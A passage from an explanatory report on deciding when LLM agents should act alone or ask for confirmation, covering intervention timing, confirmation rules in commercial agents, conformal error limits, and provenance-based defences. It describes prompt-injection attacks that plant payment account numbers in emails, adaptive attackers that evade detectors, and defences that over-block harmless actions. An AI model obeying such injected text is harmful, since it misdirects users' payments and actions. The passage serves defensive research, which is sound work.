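- a critique from a checker that could inspect a copy of the environment
- an action chosen by a stronger model
- advice based on a list of mistakes from earlier failed runs

This produced about 82,000 continuations, each of which they compared with the original run.

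On AppWorld, a classifier that used 14 measures of uncertainty predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But when Li and colleagues intervened at a random step in successful runs, every kind of message lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

The most uncertain step was rarely the best place to intervene. For each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much the advice helped, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. The median correlation was only 0.15 even for the best measure, the probability of "True" in the model's assessment of its own work. That measure still picked the best step more often than chance, but it was one of the worst at predicting which of Gemma's runs would fail, so an engineer choosing by AUROC would probably have rejected it.

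In runs that a correction could save, the most helpful place to intervene was in the middle, but the first step that a judge considered wrong was usually in the last third, so finding the agent's mistake didn't show when to intervene. Advice may work better before a mistake is visible, when the agent still has time to change its approach. The best step also depended on the kind of message. The runs that the four kinds could save overlapped moderately, but the best steps for intervening hardly overlapped at all.

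Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the measured change in score from all 14 uncertainty measures and the step number. Their method, Value of Steering (VoS), gives advice at the step with the highest predicted benefit, but only if that benefit is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that VoS would interrupt no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. This limit may not hold exactly on new tasks.

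VoS can work during a run or after it. Afterwards, it examines the completed run, returns to an earlier step and lets the agent try again. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Task and model | Unmodified | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
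| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

VoS improved on the unmodified agent in all 12 comparisons, by 7.8 points on average. It beat the strongest of five earlier methods in 11 of them, by 2.9 points on average over all 12. About two thirds of the total gain over the unmodified agent came from ALFWorld, and the average gain on the other two benchmarks was 3.8 points. For Qwen on ALFWorld, giving advice in every run raised the score to 69.0, so much of the gain there came from the advice itself. On AppWorld, intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points but raised Gemma's.

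Part of any gain might also come from giving the agent another attempt. Li and colleagues checked this by returning to the same steps without adding a message. After they subtracted the effect of this second attempt, VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Learning from measured outcomes also mattered. When they trained the same system to predict failure instead, it scored 69.3 after the run with Gemma on AppWorld, barely above the unmodified agent's 69.0.

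The method is hard to apply to real payments because its training data require rerunning the agent from every step, and a company can't send the same invoice 20 times to see which warning works best. Returning to an earlier step after the run also requires an environment that the agent can reset. The benchmark scores measure how well the agent completed its task. On AppWorld, a run that pays the wrong person scores zero, the same as one that pays nobody, so the scores don't reward VoS for taking extra care with irreversible actions.

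Both models are moderately sized, and their different reactions to constant advice suggest that results for one model may not hold for another. Li and colleagues needed open models because their measures use token probabilities. Stated confidence was a poor substitute, as Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps, and a system that relied only on stated confidence gained at most about a third as much as VoS on AppWorld.

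### When deployed agents ask for confirmation

Developers of commercial agents mostly use simpler rules based on the type of action. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI considered how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it when writing the rules for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser.

A version of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 divides actions into three groups. The user must take over for the final step of a password change and for bypassing a browser's security warning. The agent must always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or installs new software. For actions such as uploading a file or logging in to a requested site, permission in the user's original instructions is enough.

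A newer version of the guide, with examples for GPT-6.2, recommends asking for approval before making changes and checking the saved result before reporting success. In one example, OpenAI puts the approval rule in the developer's own program, which lets the agent enter only one particular name and click only one particular button, however confident the model is.

ChatGPT users can also choose whether the system asks before every action in a connected app, asks only before changes, or approves low-risk actions automatically, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* states that its agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service.

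None of these rules sets a confidence level below which the agent must ask. Uncertainty has a smaller effect, through the model's own judgement. In its older guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask if the user's permission is unclear or something on the screen looks suspicious, and to let it ask questions when it can't continue without the user's help.

A rule based on the type of action would make the invoice agent stop before paying, even if it had copied an old account number and was almost certain the number was right. But the agent would have made the mistake earlier, when it read the record, and reading usually needs no approval. The person who approves the payment sees only the wrong number, and will catch the mistake only by comparing it with another source. The confirmation request would be more useful if it showed where the number came from and when the agent read it.

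Such a rule also treats every payment alike. If the agent were right 99.99% of the time and a mistake cost 1,000, paying at once would be worth about 9.9, so asking every time would waste about 1.9 per invoice. But to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 recorded payments without a mistake.

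## Error limits and contracts for language-model actions

Confirmation rules based on action type don't account for how often the agent is right. Designers can instead measure the agent's mistakes on recorded cases and let it act alone only where mistakes are rare enough. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought this idea from robotics to language models with KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow ordinary-language instructions.

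### A robot that asks when more than one option remains

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to choose the right option and uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as confidence scores. This avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths.

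To calibrate the planner, an engineer collects scenarios in which the right option is known. The nonconformity score for each scenario is 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. If q is the conformal bound on this score, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The robot acts if the set contains one option and asks a person to choose if it contains several. With q = 0.85, the cutoff is 15%, so an invoice agent that gave one firm 80% and another 17% would ask which to pay. At 90% and 8%, it would pay the first firm.

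If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the set omits the right option. Its plans therefore succeed at the chosen rate even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and made the threshold slightly stricter so the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

In a task with several steps, each situation depends on the robot's earlier actions, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in a right option at any step. The calibration data include only situations that follow correct actions. This is enough because, if every set so far has contained the right option, the robot or the person has chosen it, and the robot is still in a situation of the kind the data cover. This avoids policy-induced shift, but only if someone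 who knows the right answer is always available.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of choosing the right plan 75% of the time. It did so in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it could not ask for help, but it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. Its plans still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

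The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. For the invoice agent, this would mean assuming that every tool output is true.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) give the model worked examples of how to reason about ambiguous requests before they apply conformal prediction. They also measure how often the robot asks about a clear instruction and how often it is certain but wrong, since a single help rate does not distinguish these errors. A robot may also ask the wrong question, for example by offering an apple to someone who wanted a soda.

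*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead trains the model to produce smaller sets. It adds a penalty when the set contains the right action and the model's confidence in another action is also above the threshold. The penalty is close to zero when the right action is missing, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude others. The engineer calibrates the trained model again before using it.

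### Limiting harmful actions

A prediction set works well when there are a few options. An agent that operates a phone can tap anywhere on the screen, so *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits the rate of harmful actions instead. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, given the screen and the user's original goal. Conformal risk control then sets the highest score at which the agent may act alone. If an action scores higher, another model decides whether to stop, have the agent reconsider or ask the user.

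On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, the agent carried out 89.95% of its proposed actions automatically. The harmful actions it carried out made up 2.42% of all steps, or about 2.7% of the actions carried out. The guarantee applies only to the share of all steps. An agent that carried out 10% of its proposed actions could therefore meet a 5% limit even if half of the actions it carried out were harmful. The limit is also an average per step, so a 20-step task could contain one harmful action on average.

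On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, the system allowed harmful actions at 4.4% of steps, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without this protection. However, it carried out 80% of steps, while AutoGLM carried out only 44%. On another benchmark, it detected 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones.

### A separate limit for each kind of argument

A single tool call can mix harmless and dangerous values. To pay an invoice, an agent fills in an account, an amount and a line of reference text. Text from the supplier's email may shape the reference but should not determine the account. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore sort these values, called arguments, into roles that include targets (such as accounts and email recipients), credentials, commands and content. They count a violation when untrusted text changes an argument against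 the user's intent and the system lets the changed argument through.

A limit on the average violation rate can allow a much higher rate in rare roles. Suppose a company's agent fills in 1,000 arguments, of which 120 are payment targets. A 1% limit allows 10 violations. If all 10 are in targets, the violation rate for targets is 10/120, or about 8%. In general, an overall limit α allows a rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of the arguments. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% for targets using only the overall average, the company would have to lower its limit to 0.12%, which could block many harmless arguments.

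Rahman and colleagues instead calibrate each role separately. A detector gives every argument a score for how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it, and the argument passes if its score is at most τ. For role r, with n_r recorded arguments and a limit α_r, the engineer chooses the largest τ for which

(V_r(τ) + 1)/(n_r + 1) ≤ α_r,

where V_r(τ) is the number of recorded violations that would pass. With 299 recorded targets and a 1% limit, the threshold can let through at most two of them.

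Even if none pass, the left side is 1/(n_r + 1), so that is the lowest limit that can be certified. Certifying a 1% limit requires at least 99 recorded arguments. The invoice agent, which can tolerate an error rate of about 0.2%, would need 499, with no violation among those that pass.

The experiments had 145 to 531 recorded targets per model but never more than 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with targets and commands under one limit. This brings back the averaging problem, so the guarantee covers the group but not credentials on their own. No credential violations got through in the tests, but a 1% limit for credentials alone, with 95% confidence, would require about 300 examples, and there were only 91 across all six models.

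They tested the method on two benchmarks of attacks on tool-using agents. On AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and office work, a 10% overall limit allowed violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's targets, while separate limits allowed none. On InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was 2.9% under a 10% limit, but every attacked target got through. Separate limits again kept target violations at zero.

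The protection greatly reduced how many tasks the agents completed. With a 1% limit on targets, violation rates for the six models were 0% to 0.3%, but the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks. These tests used a detector that could read the attacker's goal, which a real detector could not do.

The next table shows averages for a detector that engineers could use in practice. The system could reject a call with a suspicious argument or replace the argument with a trusted value.

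| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting calls | Tasks completed, replacing values | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One fixed threshold for all arguments | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate calibrated limits | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Stopping the last two percentage points of attacks may be worth this tradeoff for large payments but not for calendar entries. The results come from recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could have found another way to finish the task after the system blocked a call.

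### Rare attacks and attackers who adapt

The limit counts all arguments in a role, attacked or not. In the AgentDojo data, 85% to 94% of targets were under attack. If attackers reach only 1% of targets in real use, a 1% limit holds even if every attack succeeds. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem, because the guarantee then doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

Future attacks must still resemble the recorded ones, and attackers have a reason to make them different. When Rahman and colleagues let an attacker choose the least detectable of several successful attempts, a fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of targets, while separate limits let none through.

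A harder test removed the attackers' exact words from the text the detector could compare. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than chance. A threshold set for the earlier attacks allowed violations in 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating with separate limits reduced the average violation rate to 0.04%, but the system then changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments.

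Calibration can therefore restore the limit after an attack changes, but it can't make a poor detector useful. Calibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, which the company may get only after losing money to it.

### Calibrating whole runs

These limits all apply to single actions or arguments, but mistakes in the same run are related. A wrong search leads to a wrong record, which leads to a wrong payment. Lin and colleagues note that standard conformal methods do not directly cover steps that depend on earlier steps in this way.

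Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use the same remedy as KnowNo and treat each complete run as one case. If S_j is the estimated risk of step j, the score for a run of T steps is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

Steps with risks of 2%, 5% and 10% give a score of 16%. The formula treats the steps as independent, which they usually aren't. The guarantee still holds because the score only has to rank the runs. The method uses recorded outcomes to choose a cutoff that keeps failures among accepted runs below a chosen share of all runs.

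A failure at any step counts, even if the final answer looks fine. For example, the search may have found no support for that answer. Checking only the final answer can miss such failures. In one test, a simple program searched for a passage, answered a question from it and checked whether the passage supported the answer. The failure limit was 8%. After Opoku and Banahene made the search harder, calibrating on final answers allowed failures in 12.2% of runs, while calibrating on whole runs allowed them in 1.0%. The two methods intervened in 59% and 58% of cases, so whole-run calibration did not reduce failures just by intervening more often. Many of the other tests used simulated failures.

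The exact guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Opoku and Banahene also derive a bound for changing conditions by adding an allowance for how much the new runs differ from the recorded ones. In one test, the typical allowance was 67.5 percentage points and the actual failure rate was 0.3%. An engineer can use the allowance as a sign that the data are out of date, but it is too large to support a useful limit.

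The method can also raise an alarm during a run. Its guarantee limits how often the alarm sounds when the risk is acceptable, but not how often it misses a failure. Rejecting a run at the end is too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action, such as making a payment. The engineer would have to calibrate on runs up to the payment and decide at that point whether to reject the run.

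How much work is left for people depends on whether the system can identify its bad runs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose a review rule on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on another. The cases were clinical audits, in which agents answer questions about patient records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

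### Acting when similar cases went well

Another approach is to compare the current case with similar past ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, have three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up past debates with similar confidence and calculates how often their answers were right. It then subtracts one allowance for differences between the cases and another for sampling error. The system acts as soon as the result is high enough, and passes the question to a person if the result is still too low after the last round.

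The user chooses a limit β on the probability that the system acts and is wrong. The method divides it into

β = δ + α + ε,

where δ covers misleading calibration data, α is the remaining risk when the system acts, and ε covers information lost when it summarises a debate. In the experiments, δ was 3% and ε was 2%. A 15% limit therefore leaves 10% for α, and the system needs a lower bound of 90% before it acts.

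The sampling allowance makes strict limits impractical. With the paper's settings, the allowance is √(ln 400/(2k)) for k similar cases, or 7.6 percentage points for 512 cases, the largest number used. Even if all 512 answers were right, the bound would be at most 92.4%. Reaching the 99.8% needed for the invoice would take about 750,000 similar cases. A bound designed for rare errors would take about 3,000 cases with no mistakes, which is still a lot for one narrow kind of payment.

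On the benchmarks where the system acted often enough to be useful, it handled up to 84% of questions alone and used 9% to 12% of its error limit. This safety margin looks large because the researchers had used training data to choose limits high enough that they expected the system to use at most 10%.

The guarantee also depends on the value of ε, which the researchers set in advance. They summarize a debate by the leading answer's probability and its lead over the next answer. If the invoice agent used a similar summary, it would treat lookups in a reliable database and an unreliable one as the same case when it was equally confident in both. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions, so their results provide no direct evidence about payments or deletions.

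### What a contract for tool outputs would contain

Error limits control how often an agent fails, but they don't explain which mistakes in a tool output would cause a failure. In robotics, a perception contract does this for errors in a state estimate. A contract for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Tool output | Acceptable error | Unacceptable error |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | A few cents either way | Anything larger |
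| Due date | Slightly too early | Too late |
| Account status | "Inactive" for an active account, if the agent then asks | "Active" for a closed account |
| Account number | None | Any wrong digit |

As with the lane-keeping car, some errors matter in only one direction, and the contract depends on how the agent uses the output. If the bank rejects transfers when the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's, many wrong digits in the account number become harmless because the payment fails.

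Such a table is easy to write, but it is hard to prove that it keeps the agent safe. The proof for the car uses a formula for the controller and a model of how the car moves. No comparable formula describes what a language model will do with a given tool output, so language-model agents have no true equivalent of a perception contract. The language model might receive the correct account number and still copy it wrongly, or an irrelevant sentence in the same record might change what it does.

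Engineers can get closer by moving the decision out of the model. If an ordinary program makes the payment only when the amount, status and account number pass fixed tests, they can work out which errors the program tolerates. They still have to measure how often the tools stay within those limits, as researchers did for the landing aircraft. The available checks each catch different errors:

| Check | Malformed number | Old number in a trusted record | Number planted in an email |
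|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Yes | No | No, if the format is right |
| Comparison with an independent source | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Rule against untrusted sources | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

A schema check tests the form of a value, such as its length or type. Of the three checks, only comparison with another source tests whether the value is true, and it works only if the other source doesn't share the same error. Software agents have an advantage over robots here. An invoice agent can often consult the bank or call the supplier, but a car on an ordinary road can't look up its true position.

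### Rules about where a value came from

The third kind of check has the strongest guarantees, but they concern who can influence an action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, in which one language model writes a plan using only the user's request and another reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies rules before every tool call, so it can block a payment to an account number that came from an email, however convincing the email was.

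Untrusted data can still affect the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a tool output may decide which planned branch the agent takes, though it can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay when the account is active and otherwise ask, a false "active" leads to a payment without breaking this guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that features such as exceptions make it hard to prove strong limits on information flow.

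*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. In a basic agent that uses these labels, reading one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, so a strict policy would block every important action after that. FIDES instead stores the email in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the planning model needs to know something about the email, a separate model reads it and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Such an answer has little room for hidden instructions, but it may still be wrong.

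With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. On average, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under policy checks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES protect the planning model by keeping untrusted text out of its context.

PACT, from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a contract in form. It gives each argument a role, a minimum level of trust and a list of forbidden sources. When the agent combines several values, the result is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. A webpage can therefore supply the text of an email but not its recipient. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped all attacks on the three strongest of five models. These three models completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more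 than with CaMeL.

PACT's guarantee assumes that the roles and sources are correct. When the system worked them out automatically for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right. If these errors were independent, it would get both right for about two thirds of arguments. It treats doubtful cases as less trusted, so some errors will block harmless calls rather than let attacks through. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that make the agent choose the wrong tool, or harmful text inside an argument that is allowed to contain untrusted content.

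None of these rules checks whether a trusted value is correct. If the company's database still holds a supplier's old account number, the payment goes ahead because the number comes from an approved source, while the correct number is blocked if the supplier sends it by email. An engineer could add a separate rule requiring a second source for changed account numbers.

A value can also change between the check and the action. *PACE* (2026) freezes every argument before checking it, either by copying the value or by recording which version of a file or record the agent used. If neither is possible, it blocks the call. It also lists the effects the call should have, including which resource will change. These steps ensure that an agent paying a supplier uses the account that passed the check, but the supplier may have closed that account since the record was last updated.
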